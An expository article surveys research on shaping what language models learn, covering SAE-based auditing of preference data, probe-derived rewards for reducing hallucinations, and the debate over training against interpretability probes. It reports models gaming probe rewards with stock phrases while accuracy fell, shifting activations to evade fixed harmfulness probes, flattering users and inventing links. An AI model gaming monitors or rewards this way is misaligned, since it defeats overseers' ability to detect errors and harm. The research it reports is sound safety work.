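Suppose a model is equally likely to give a flattering answer or a plain one, the rewards are 2 and 1, and $\beta = 1$. After training, the probability of the flattering answer is

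$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.73$$

Now let $s$ be a flattery score, 1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the plain one, and replace the reward with

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

With $\lambda = 1$, both answers have a reward of 1, and the probability returns to 50%.

The subtraction works properly only if flattery was the only reason for the higher reward. Suppose flattery accounted for 0.6 of the difference and a clearer explanation for the other 0.4. Setting $\lambda = 0.6$ would leave the flattering answer at 60%, which reflects its clearer explanation, but $\lambda = 1$ would remove the credit for clarity too. Bhalla and colleagues assume that the reward is a sum of independent terms, one for each concept, and they attribute their main failures to concepts that are not independent.

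### From pairs of answers to a list of concepts

The main experiments used Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 released with its Olmo models. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers had already fine-tuned on ordinary example answers. They trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on this model and used it to search the data in five steps:

1. Group features that tend to fire together, because one behaviour may involve many narrow features. This gave 814 groups.
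2. Sort the pairs into 512 topics by the features that fire in either answer, ignoring which answer is preferred.
3. For each pair and feature group, take the share of features that appear only in the preferred answer, and subtract the share that appear only in the rejected one.
4. Compare the average of this difference, $u$, inside a topic with its average outside: $\Delta = \bar{u}_{\text{in}} - \bar{u}_{\text{out}}$.
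5. Split the data in half, keep the results that have the same sign in both halves, and rank them.

Suppose the average for refusal features is −0.30 among requests framed as fiction and +0.05 among other requests. Then $\Delta = -0.35$, which suggests the model will learn to refuse requests framed as fiction less often. The comparison with the other requests matters because preferred answers may be longer, which would give them more features of almost every kind.

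A second search looks within one kind of prompt for differences between the answers. It can separate data that favour refusing dangerous requests from data that favour refusing harmless ones. Goodfire's viewer lets a person browse these differences and see how large each one is and whether it passed the check in step 5.

(An earlier method, *SAFER* (2025), also compares SAE features on preferred and rejected answers, but in a *reward model*, and asks GPT-4o which of them concern safety.)

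Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on Dolci and measured how its answers changed. The first search's predictions for the feature groups explained 90% of the variation in the measured changes ($R^2$ = 0.9). The second search's $R^2$ was 0.58, partly because many of its prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. Both tests used answers to Dolci's own prompts and relied on the same SAE for the predictions and the outcomes. The results are good evidence that training on the data shifts these features as predicted, but a separate test is needed to show whether a feature's label describes the resulting behaviour.

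### What the model learned from Dolci

The first search found pairs in which the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request and the rejected one refused. Many of the requests used a fictional setting as an excuse. Training on Dolci raised the model's average rate of harmful responses from 15.7% to 21.7% across a set of safety tests. The rate also rose for two Olmo models, and for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a different preference dataset.

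The second search found stranger habits. After training, the model was more likely to praise users for nonsensical physics questions, name the benchmark that a question came from, and offer links on sensitive topics, almost all of which were invented. It was also more likely to write a genre of fan fiction in which a character relaxes in a pond and passes gas, and the smell kills the fish. In the preference pairs for these requests, the preferred answer wrote the scene and the rejected one politely declined.

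A standard evaluation could easily have missed the physics habit, because the model's scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed. Ai2 (2026) likewise warns that training which improves a model overall may strengthen a behaviour nobody thought to test for.

### Four ways to keep a trait out

Once a person has chosen a trait to block, developers have four main options:

| Intervention | What changes during training | Example for flattery |
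|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The data | Remove pairs, or individual words, that express flattery |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompt | Ask for flattery in the prompt, then drop the request after training |
| Steering | The activations | Push the model towards flattery, then stop after training |
| Reward shaping | The reward | Subtract a flattery score |

The middle two can prevent a trait by encouraging it during training. In the two-answer example, the model starts with a 50% probability of flattery and learns to flatter because the training signal favours flattery 73% of the time. If a prompt already raises the probability to 73%, the model can match the training signal without changing its weights. When the developer removes the prompt, the probability falls back to 50%.

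Reward shaping needs a small adaptation here, because these experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the adjusted loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta_\theta + \lambda(s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

$\Delta_\theta$ measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than it did at the start of training, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the trait scores of the preferred and rejected answers. At the start, $\Delta_\theta = 0$, and the strength of the pair's push on the model is $1 - \sigma(0) = 0.5$. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher for flattery and $\lambda = 1$, the strength drops to $1 - \sigma(2) \approx 0.12$. A negative $\lambda$ raises the strength instead, which reinforces the trait.

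To test all four, Bhalla and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B five traits, one at a time: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, and bringing up goblins. They altered about 5% of the preference pairs so that the preferred answer showed the trait. They also rewrote about 5% of the example answers used in the earlier fine-tuning, because it is hard to teach a behaviour through preference training if the model almost never produces it. These changes were enough to make the model mention goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test questions.

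All four interventions could substantially reduce the traits. Filtering was less reliable for broader traits because the researchers removed individual words. This works for "goblin", but overconfidence is harder to link to particular words. The conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers knew which trait to remove, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the altered pairs and the examples used to find the trait's direction.

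### Persona vectors and concept ablation

Two of the earlier methods that Bhalla and colleagues build on also intervene on activations during training. One, *preventative steering*, from a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and others, uses *persona vectors*, activation directions for character traits. Software can find such a vector from a written description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Developers add the vector at every token during fine-tuning and remove it before deployment.

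*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues also introduced in 2025, deletes the concept instead. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, a simple form of ablation is

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

This leaves the activation with no component along $v$. Preventative steering supplies the trait, so the model needs to learn less of it to fit the data. Ablation makes the direction unavailable during training, so the model has to fit the data without it.

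In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved scores on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked whether it also preserved safety. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait's score from 4–34% to 89–100%. At the strongest setting, preventative steering still left sycophancy at 28–76% and hallucination at 70–95%.

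Safety changed much more than hallucination did. With the hallucination vector, the rate of compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench fell from 61% to 22% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 72% to 4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 6% for Qwen2.5-14B. Much of this drop may have come from undoing damage caused by the hallucination data, which seemed to weaken refusals on its own. With the sycophancy vector, Llama's HarmBench rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on another safety test fell.

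Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small differences could be noise. But MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points as they changed the strength of any one vector, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed even the largest safety changes.

### Blocking one trait and changing another

Bhalla and colleagues looked for side effects by trying to block bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes one at a time. A program can count these exactly, so the test did not need an LLM judge. Reward shaping and word-level filtering worked best overall, but blocking one formatting habit usually reduced the others too. A probe for one habit often responded to decorative formatting in general.

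SAE features were more selective but reduced formatting less. An SAE may have separate features for bold text in different contexts, such as web pages and scientific documents, and blocking one of them leaves the others. Someone who wants plainer answers may welcome the broader effect, but someone who wants to remove emojis and keep tables would not. (*SteerRM* (2026) tackles formatting at a different stage, by suppressing the relevant SAE features in the reward model when it scores answers.)

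The researchers also tried to restore the lost refusals. The table gives the rate of harmful responses, then the rate of compliance with harmless requests. The last two columns use each method's best setting.

| Model | Before preference training | Ordinary DPO | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
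| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100.0% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

Filtering removed the 5% of pairs that most strongly favoured compliance over refusal. Both filtering and reward shaping kept average accuracy within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO. Bhalla and colleagues prefer reward shaping because it can make a model safer than the data alone would. But on three of the four models, the refusal rate for harmless requests was at least 8 percentage points higher with reward shaping than with filtering. Filtering may therefore be the better choice for a chatbot that mostly receives harmless requests, although weaker reward shaping might narrow the gap.

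Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement in refusals. Steering the preferred answers also did poorly. The researchers hoped it would make the model learn refusal more strongly, but training made the model's refusal direction less effective. They suggest that training rewarded the model for working around the steering. Steering the rejected answers worked better. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it lowered the rate of harmful responses to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% for steering the preferred answers.

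### Habits that survive filtering

The narrow habits from the second search were much harder to remove. For each habit, the table gives each method's best result on 100 test prompts. Lower is better in every row.

| Habit | Before preference training | Ordinary DPO | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark behind a question | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |
| Fan-fiction clichés (score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | – |
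| Invented links (number) | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Praise for physics questions (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | – | 1.80 |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it was small. The researchers had removed 9,732 pairs whose preferred answer contained a web address. The model still invented far more links than it did before preference training, so it probably learned to do so partly from pairs without links. For example, a general preference for answers that look well sourced could also encourage links.

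The fan fiction may have a similar explanation. The researchers found many more of these stories in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage. Other preference pairs that reward fiction could then strengthen a habit the model already had. Searching for pairs that display a habit therefore doesn't always find all the pairs that cause it.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

*Training-data attribution* starts from a behaviour and looks for the examples responsible. The standard tool, the *influence function*, estimates how giving an example more weight in training would change the model's output on a test prompt. It often picks examples that share words with the prompt. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure the effect on a concept's direction $v$ instead. If $f_v$ is the concept's strength on the test prompt, the estimated influence of a training example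 $z$ is

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$ shows how the example's loss changes with the model's weights, $\nabla_\theta f_v$ shows how the concept's strength changes with them, and $H$ accounts for the curvature of the training loss.

This takes a lot of computation, so they also tested two shortcuts. The *vector filter* scores an example by the concept's strength in its activations, $v \cdot a(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the training answer. The *projection difference* subtracts the concept's strength in $y'$, the answer the model would already give:

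$$v \cdot \big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

The subtraction helps because a model learns little from an answer that resembles its own. For 1,000 examples, concept influence took 1,170 seconds, the projection difference took 142 seconds, and the vector filter took 57 seconds.

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They removed the examples that ranked highest for an "evil" persona, retrained the model and measured how evil its answers were. Concept influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset. The shortcuts also did well when the training data resembled the test questions. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on wrong answers to school mathematics problems, which look nothing like evil advice.

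On a real dataset of conversations with an assistant, the vector filter, which was the fastest method, did best. Training on all the data raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Part of the safety gain may come from training on less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of data.

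Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* also uses activations, matching a change in the model's behaviour to training examples with similar activation vectors. It then edits the data and retrains the model to check the match. The retraining is more convincing than the matching because it can expose cases like the invented links, where removing the obvious examples does not remove the behaviour.

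### Could a language model just read the data?

An LLM could also read the pairs and report what the preferred answers have in common. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* argues that an LLM would have to guess what the target model will learn, whereas its own method can measure this directly. The paper does not test the two approaches against each other. "Directly" is also too strong, because the SAE measures how the answers differ, and whether the model will learn those differences is still a prediction.

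An LLM would probably recognise most of the problems found in Dolci if it read the right pairs. The links, the dead fish and the praise for nonsense physics are all visible in the text, and Goodfire's pipeline already uses GPT-5-mini to describe its groups. Finding the right pairs is harder, because a problem that affects 0.1% of Dolci appears in only about 260 pairs. But an LLM could note how the answers differ in each pair, and ordinary software could group and count the notes. The success of the word-counting classifier in AxBench is another reason not to assume that SAE features would work better than this simpler method.

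The case for using an SAE is stronger when the text gives no visible clue to what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that language models can pass on traits through hidden signals in training data. An LLM reading such data might not detect these signals, though it is unclear whether an SAE would do better. A fair comparison would give both methods the same dataset and computing budget, record which behaviours each predicts will increase, and then train the model to check the predictions.

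## Using a model's internal signals as training rewards

Reward shaping by concept adjusts a training signal that developers already have, but for many behaviours they cannot afford to produce one. A program can check whether code passes its tests, so reinforcement learning works well for programming. Checking a biography means looking up every name and date in it, and a training run can need millions of checked answers.

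In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) compute rewards from a model's own activations. These activations often carry information about whether a claim the model has written is false, even when the text sounds confident. The researchers had an expensive fact-checker label a large set of claims, trained probes to predict the labels from activations, and used the probe scores as rewards.

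Parts of the idea are older. *Q-Probe* (2024) used a linear probe on a model's activations to choose among 48 candidate programs, and *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a method that trains on internal signals without any outside reward. Unlike that method, Goodfire's probes depend on outside labels, so the reward does not come from the model alone.

Goodfire's announcement of *Features as Rewards* gives some possible reasons why a model would write a claim that its own activations mark as doubtful. The model may be unsure whether the task calls for facts or invention, earlier training may have rewarded confident prose, or the parts that check facts may have little influence on the parts that generate text.

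### From a false claim to a reward

The experiments used Gemma-3-12B-IT and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, used web search to check nearly five million claims in Gemma's answers and found 23% of them unsupported.

In one answer, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. The Commission actually blocked the deal in 2019. The system handles such a claim in four steps:

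1. A *localization probe* reads the activations token by token and finds the words that make a checkable claim.
2. A *classification probe* estimates the probability that the claim is false. If this is at least 0.7, the system flags the claim.
3. The model chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the flagged claim, and writes a short continuation. Here it wrote that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005, which is a retraction. A correction would have had to supply the right year.
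4. A *retraction probe* or a *correction probe* estimates the probability that the continuation deals with the error properly.

The probes in steps 1 and 2 make up the *monitor*. On held-out data, the classification probe scored a random false claim higher than a random true one 94% of the time.

The reward combines the score from step 4 with two checks on the writing. In simplified form, it is

$$r = \text{legibility} \times \text{relevance} \times \text{probe score}$$

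A correction with scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8 earns

$$0.9 \times 1.0 \times 0.8 = 0.72$$

Because the scores are multiplied, a high probe score cannot make up for gibberish. In the experiments, the original Gemma gave yes-or-no judgments of legibility and relevance. A correction that passed both checks usually received the probe's score, up to 0.95, while an irrelevant one received 0 and an illegible one −0.2.

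Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers made retractions less rewarding. With $p$ as the probe score, a retraction earned roughly

$$0.65\,(p - \lambda)$$

The penalty $\lambda$ started at zero and rose whenever retractions made up more than 40% of retractions and corrections combined. If $p = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a retraction gets a reward of 0.455, while a correction with the same probe score gets 0.8. After 60 training steps, the model properly retracted 50% of the false claims that the monitor caught and corrected only 3%. By step 360, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

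### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The table shows the drop in false claims per answer, averaged over their three evaluation runs.

| System | False claims per answer | Total reduction | Needs the monitor at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – | No |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% | No |
| Corrections and retractions inserted as the model writes | 9.6 | 45% | Yes |
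| Same system, not counting errors that the insertions resolve | 7.4 | 58% | Yes |

Someone who downloads only the trained weights therefore gets a 10% reduction. The other 48 percentage points require software that runs the probes while the model writes, stops at each flagged claim, and inserts the model's response.

The largest share, 35 points, comes from the effect of these insertions on the rest of the answer. Correcting an early mistake prevents later claims that would have built on it, and may also make the model more cautious. The total number of claims per answer fell from 63.6 to 59.1, too small a drop to explain the improvement.

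The last 13 points come from the corrections and retractions themselves. Of the 9.6 false claims still present, the monitor caught 5.4, and the model properly corrected or retracted 3.1, mostly by retracting them. But the monitor also flagged 0.9 true claims per answer, and the trained model retracted or wrongly changed nearly all of them. The net gain was 2.2 claims, or about 13% of the original 17.5.

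The original Gemma had kept between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged. During training, maintaining a claim always earned zero reward, even if the claim was true, so the model learned to back down whenever the monitor flagged something.

Without any training, using the monitor to insert the original Gemma's own corrections and retractions reduced hallucinations by about 31%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data used to build the reward probes raised this to 39% in a single run, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 57%. With the monitor running, the probe rewards therefore added about 26 percentage points to the reduction. The headline 58% also involved generating 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose one, which added little.

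### Costs and side effects

The first 300 training steps used about 9.8 million rewards. Prasad and colleagues estimate that getting these from Gemini would have cost at least $344,064 in web searches, roughly 90 times the $3,818 that their own method cost in computing time.

The comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Gemini checked every claim twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. If each request cost the same as in the researchers' estimate, the labels would have cost about $58,000, and the saving on a single training run would be less than sixfold. Developers can reuse the labels, so the saving would grow with further runs.

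Asking Gemma to grade its own responses would avoid the need for labels, but it worked much less well than using the probes. The researchers generated 256 responses from the original Gemma to each flagged claim, then had either the probes or Gemma's own ratings choose the best. The probes' choices resolved 34% of the false claims that the monitor had caught, compared with 22% for Gemma's. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the model hallucinate more. The activations may contain information that Gemma fails to use when asked for a rating. But the probes may also have done better because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while Gemma had only a prompt.

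Training had little effect on other abilities. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by one percentage point or less, and MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. These tests used the trained model without the monitor, so they did not measure problems caused by the insertions. About 3% of answers with insertions went badly wrong. In one, the model was discussing the real court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* when it falsely claimed to know of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

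Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results. The researchers checked over 500 examples by hand, but any mistake Gemini makes consistently could have passed into the probes without affecting the 58%.

### Why training against a probe is controversial

A probe detects whatever distinguished true claims from false ones in its training data, and that may include features other than truth. A model trained to score well on the probe can do so by becoming more truthful or by changing those other features. In the second case, the model still makes false claims, and the developers have lost a way to detect them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

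*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known versions of the objection to training on a model's internal signals. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and Zvi Mowshowitz called this "the Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025. Byrnes agrees with them about straightforward uses on language models.

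Goodfire accepts in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that a model can learn to fool a probe if training sends gradients through the probe, because the gradients show exactly how to change the activations to get a better score. *Features as Rewards* avoids this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model in training writes a correction, the frozen copy reads the text, and the probe scores the frozen copy's activations. Changes to the trained model's own activations therefore don't affect the score unless the text changes too.

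But it can still affect the score through its choice of words. If false corrections happen to score higher when they begin with "According to official records", reinforcement learning will make that phrase more common, even though no gradient passes through the probe. Byrnes makes a similar point about a different design, where a system that happens to find a way to deceive without triggering a probe will learn to repeat it. Freezing the copy therefore prevents one kind of evasion, but not the ordinary problem of a reward responding to the wrong features of a text.

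In Goodfire's experiment, the model seems to have become more accurate. It made false claims less often, according to checks by Gemini that used web searches and not the probes. The monitor caught 61% of false claims after training, compared with 62% before. The reward probes were equally good at choosing responses whether they read the trained model's activations or the original's. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this could change with further training.

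### A correctness probe that failed as a reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, shows how badly a probe reward can fail. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, a task where a program can check answers exactly. A linear probe on the model's activations scored a random correct solution higher than a random wrong one 98% of the time. When the researchers used the probe only to choose the best of 16 answers, accuracy rose from 55% to 67%.

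They then made the probe's score the only reward. Over 100 training steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. Accuracy barely changed for roughly the first 30 steps, so a shorter experiment could have missed the problem.

The model had learned to write in a style that the probe associated with correct answers. In a second run, from an earlier version of the model, every response contained at least three of seven stock patterns, such as "let me" and "step by step". Only 15% of responses did when the exact checker was the reward. The model was asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, and it wrote $(62-58)\times(89-68)$, which equals 84.

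This result weakens the case for relying on a frozen copy. Yeung and Ramaswamy also ran the probe on a frozen copy. Unlike Goodfire, they replaced the copy with the latest version of the model in each round, which may have made evasion easier. But the stock phrases were in the text, so a permanently frozen copy would also have processed them.

Goodfire's experiment may have avoided this failure for several reasons. Its model was 24 times larger, and its probes used attention to combine information from many tokens. The probes' training data also included many failed corrections, because 73% of the original Gemma's attempts had not fixed the error. A corrective tone was therefore probably a poor predictor of success. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these reasons mattered.

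Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the exact checker's, so that a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. This is a good safeguard when an exact checker exists, but researchers use probes on hallucinations because they have no checker that is easy to run.

### Probes that change with the model

Another way to stop a model from evading a probe is to keep updating the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tested this with a more direct method than Goodfire's. The researchers ran harmfulness probes on the model being trained and backpropagated gradients through them, with a penalty to discourage other changes to the model's behaviour.

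When the probe's weights stayed fixed, the model's activations soon shifted to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the model continued to give harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much less common, and average scores on three general benchmarks stayed within 5% of their original level. The same approach made Qwen3-14B more honest on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

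The harmless answers were sometimes strange. One model had lost its ability to refuse requests before the experiment. After training, it answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, interpreting "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish. The training had taught it to avoid harmful content, but it still rarely refused outright.

In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (Nanda, 2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had warned that regularly retraining probes pressures the model to hide the property in a different way each time, until perhaps no probe can find it. This did not happen in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, where a new probe on the trained model could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as a probe on the original model. Longer training might give a different result.

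Researchers can also use probes to choose preference data instead of scoring answers during training. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, generated five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They marked the reply with the lowest toxicity score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, then trained Gemma-3-1B on the pairs. The last column gives the chance that a new probe trained after fine-tuning scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one.

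| What chose the pairs | Toxic replies | Detection by a new probe |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 23% | – |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

The text classifier reduced toxicity the most, but it had an advantage because the researchers also used it to grade the results. The last column is surprising because the objection predicts that training against probes would damage detection more than training against a text classifier would. The study used only one training run per method and 100 test prompts, so the ranking could easily change.

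Wehner and Fritz also describe two 2025 studies with mixed results. Cundy and Gleave found that training with lie detectors can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up. Gupta and Jenner found that models learned to evade linear probes during reinforcement learning, but that attention-based probes were more robust.

### Keeping some tools for testing

Many opponents of training on internal signals want to reserve interpretability for checking finished models. If developers train a model against a lie detector, passing the lie-detector test is then weak evidence that the model is honest. Nanda thinks this is the strongest concern, but he argues that interpretability has not yet proved reliable enough for such tests. He wants more research on questions such as whether a model that learns to evade a probe also evades other tools.

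Goodfire proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training needs methods that take little compute, such as SAEs, while a developer can use slower ones, such as activation oracles, for a single check before release. The company concedes that tools that rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts may also have the same weaknesses. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath agreed that the training techniques are immature and probably unsuitable for today's most advanced models.

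## Accuracy and transparency in models for tabular data and text classification

Probes, steering and reward shaping all deal with networks that nobody can read directly. A developer can avoid this problem by using an intrinsically interpretable model where one is accurate enough. This is most realistic for tabular data, such as a bank's loan records, and for sorting texts into fixed categories. Language models can help build such a model, which then makes predictions without them.

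### What the trade-off means

The common belief that readability costs accuracy needs a more exact form before anyone can test it. Let $A(f)$ be the accuracy of a model $f$ on new data, and $I(f)$ its interpretability on some chosen scale. The most interpretable model with an accuracy of at least $a$ scores

$$I^*(a) = \max\{I(f) : A(f) \ge a\}$$

Plotting this against $a$ gives the *frontier*. It can never rise, because a stricter requirement only removes candidates. Greater accuracy requires giving up some interpretability where the frontier falls, but not where it is flat.

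The maximum covers every possible model, but a benchmark covers only the models people have built. Suppose the best five-rule classifier found so far is 78% accurate, and an opaque model reaches 83%. This gap suggests a trade-off but doesn't prove one, because a five-rule classifier with 83% accuracy might exist. Finding it would show that there was never a conflict at that level of accuracy, though a new opaque model could later reach 86% and raise the same question again.

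The answer also depends on how people measure interpretability. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas use three measures: how few variables a model uses, how few interactions it has between them, and how few variables have effects that change direction. Researchers can use such measures to compare two models of the same kind. But Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, argue that there is no consistent, objective scale for comparing models of different kinds. It is unclear, for example, whether a tree with 20 branches is easier to read than a linear model with 20 coefficients.

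### Breiman's argument and Rudin's reply

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman made the classic case that accuracy and interpretability conflict. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which average the predictions of many trees, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards, which is the approach behind post hoc explanation.

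The same paper contains the starting point for the opposite view. Breiman pointed out that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If an analyst wants a linear model with 5 of 30 available variables, there are

$$\binom{30}{5} = 142{,}506$$

possible choices, and many of them may have almost the same error.

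Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, built on this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). If many different models are nearly as accurate as the best one, she argued, at least one of them is likely to be simple. A rough calculation shows why this is attractive. Suppose a share $\rho$ of all candidate models are accurate enough, and the $N$ simple candidates are like random draws from the whole set. The chance that at least one simple model is accurate enough is

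$$1-(1-\rho)^N$$

With $\rho = 0.001$ and $N = 5{,}000$, this is 99.3%.

The weak point is the assumption that simple models are like random draws. Imagine that patients do well on either of two drugs, but badly on both or neither. A model that adds a score for each drug, $s_1$ and $s_2$, to a baseline $b$ would need

$$b+s_1>0, \quad b+s_2>0, \quad b<0, \quad b+s_1+s_2<0$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $2b+s_1+s_2>0$, and adding the last two gives $2b+s_1+s_2<0$, so no such model can exist. But a person can easily understand the rule "exactly one of the two drugs", so accuracy conflicts here with one kind of readable model.

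Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. A program called CORELS found a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that was about as accurate. Rudin also argued that readable models help analysts notice errors in the data, and that fixing these errors can improve accuracy. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and five co-authors claimed more broadly that interpretable models generally lose no accuracy, even in computer vision.

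Some older evidence supports this. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand, who found that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on how the model is used.

### Results on tabular data

The strongest transparent competitors today are mostly *additive models*, which replace each coefficient of a linear model with a curve:

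$$g(\hat{y}) = b + \sum_j s_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} m_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

For yes-or-no predictions, $g$ converts a probability into a score. The baseline is $b$, and a reader can plot $s_j$ to see how a variable such as income changes the score. The last sum is optional and covers interactions between pairs of variables. Each interaction needs a two-dimensional map. A widely used version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). The opaque models it is usually compared with are neural networks and *boosted trees*, which add up many trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.

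Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. Transparent models could still be less accurate on average under this finding.

A larger benchmark gives the average. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, went through 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented realistic prediction tasks. Their error measure depends on the task. For two classes, it is the chance that a model ranks a random negative case above a random positive one. They also calculate how far each model is from the best result on a dataset:

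$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{error} - \text{best error}}{\text{error}}$$

The table uses a 99-entry leaderboard from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The Elo ratings come from comparing models on each dataset, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000. All the models except LimiX-2 are weighted combinations of several tuned versions.

| Model | Kind | Elo | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
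| LimiX-2 | Tabular foundation model | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear | Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

A model with an Elo lead of $d$ points should win on a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of datasets, so LightGBM, which leads EBM by 156 points, should beat it on about 71% of them. The typical margin is small. If the best error on a dataset is 0.100, these gaps imply errors of about 0.121 for LightGBM, 0.126 for EBM and 0.151 for the linear model.

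EBM is much further behind the *tabular foundation models*. These networks train in advance, often on huge numbers of synthetic tables, and then use a new dataset's training rows as context for their predictions. LimiX-2's error in the same example would be 0.103. EBM's average gap was 14.4% when TabArena began in 2025, and the gap has grown mainly because newer models have lowered the best error. The leaders are still improving, and a newer version of LimiX-2 has a rating of 1,998 on a later leaderboard of 109 entries reported in *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

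Rudin's claim held up fairly well against boosted trees, but the best opaque models have since become more accurate than the best readable ones. This doesn't prove that the highest achievable accuracy falls as models become more transparent, because there may be a readable model as accurate as LimiX-2 that no one has found yet.

### Interactions and readability

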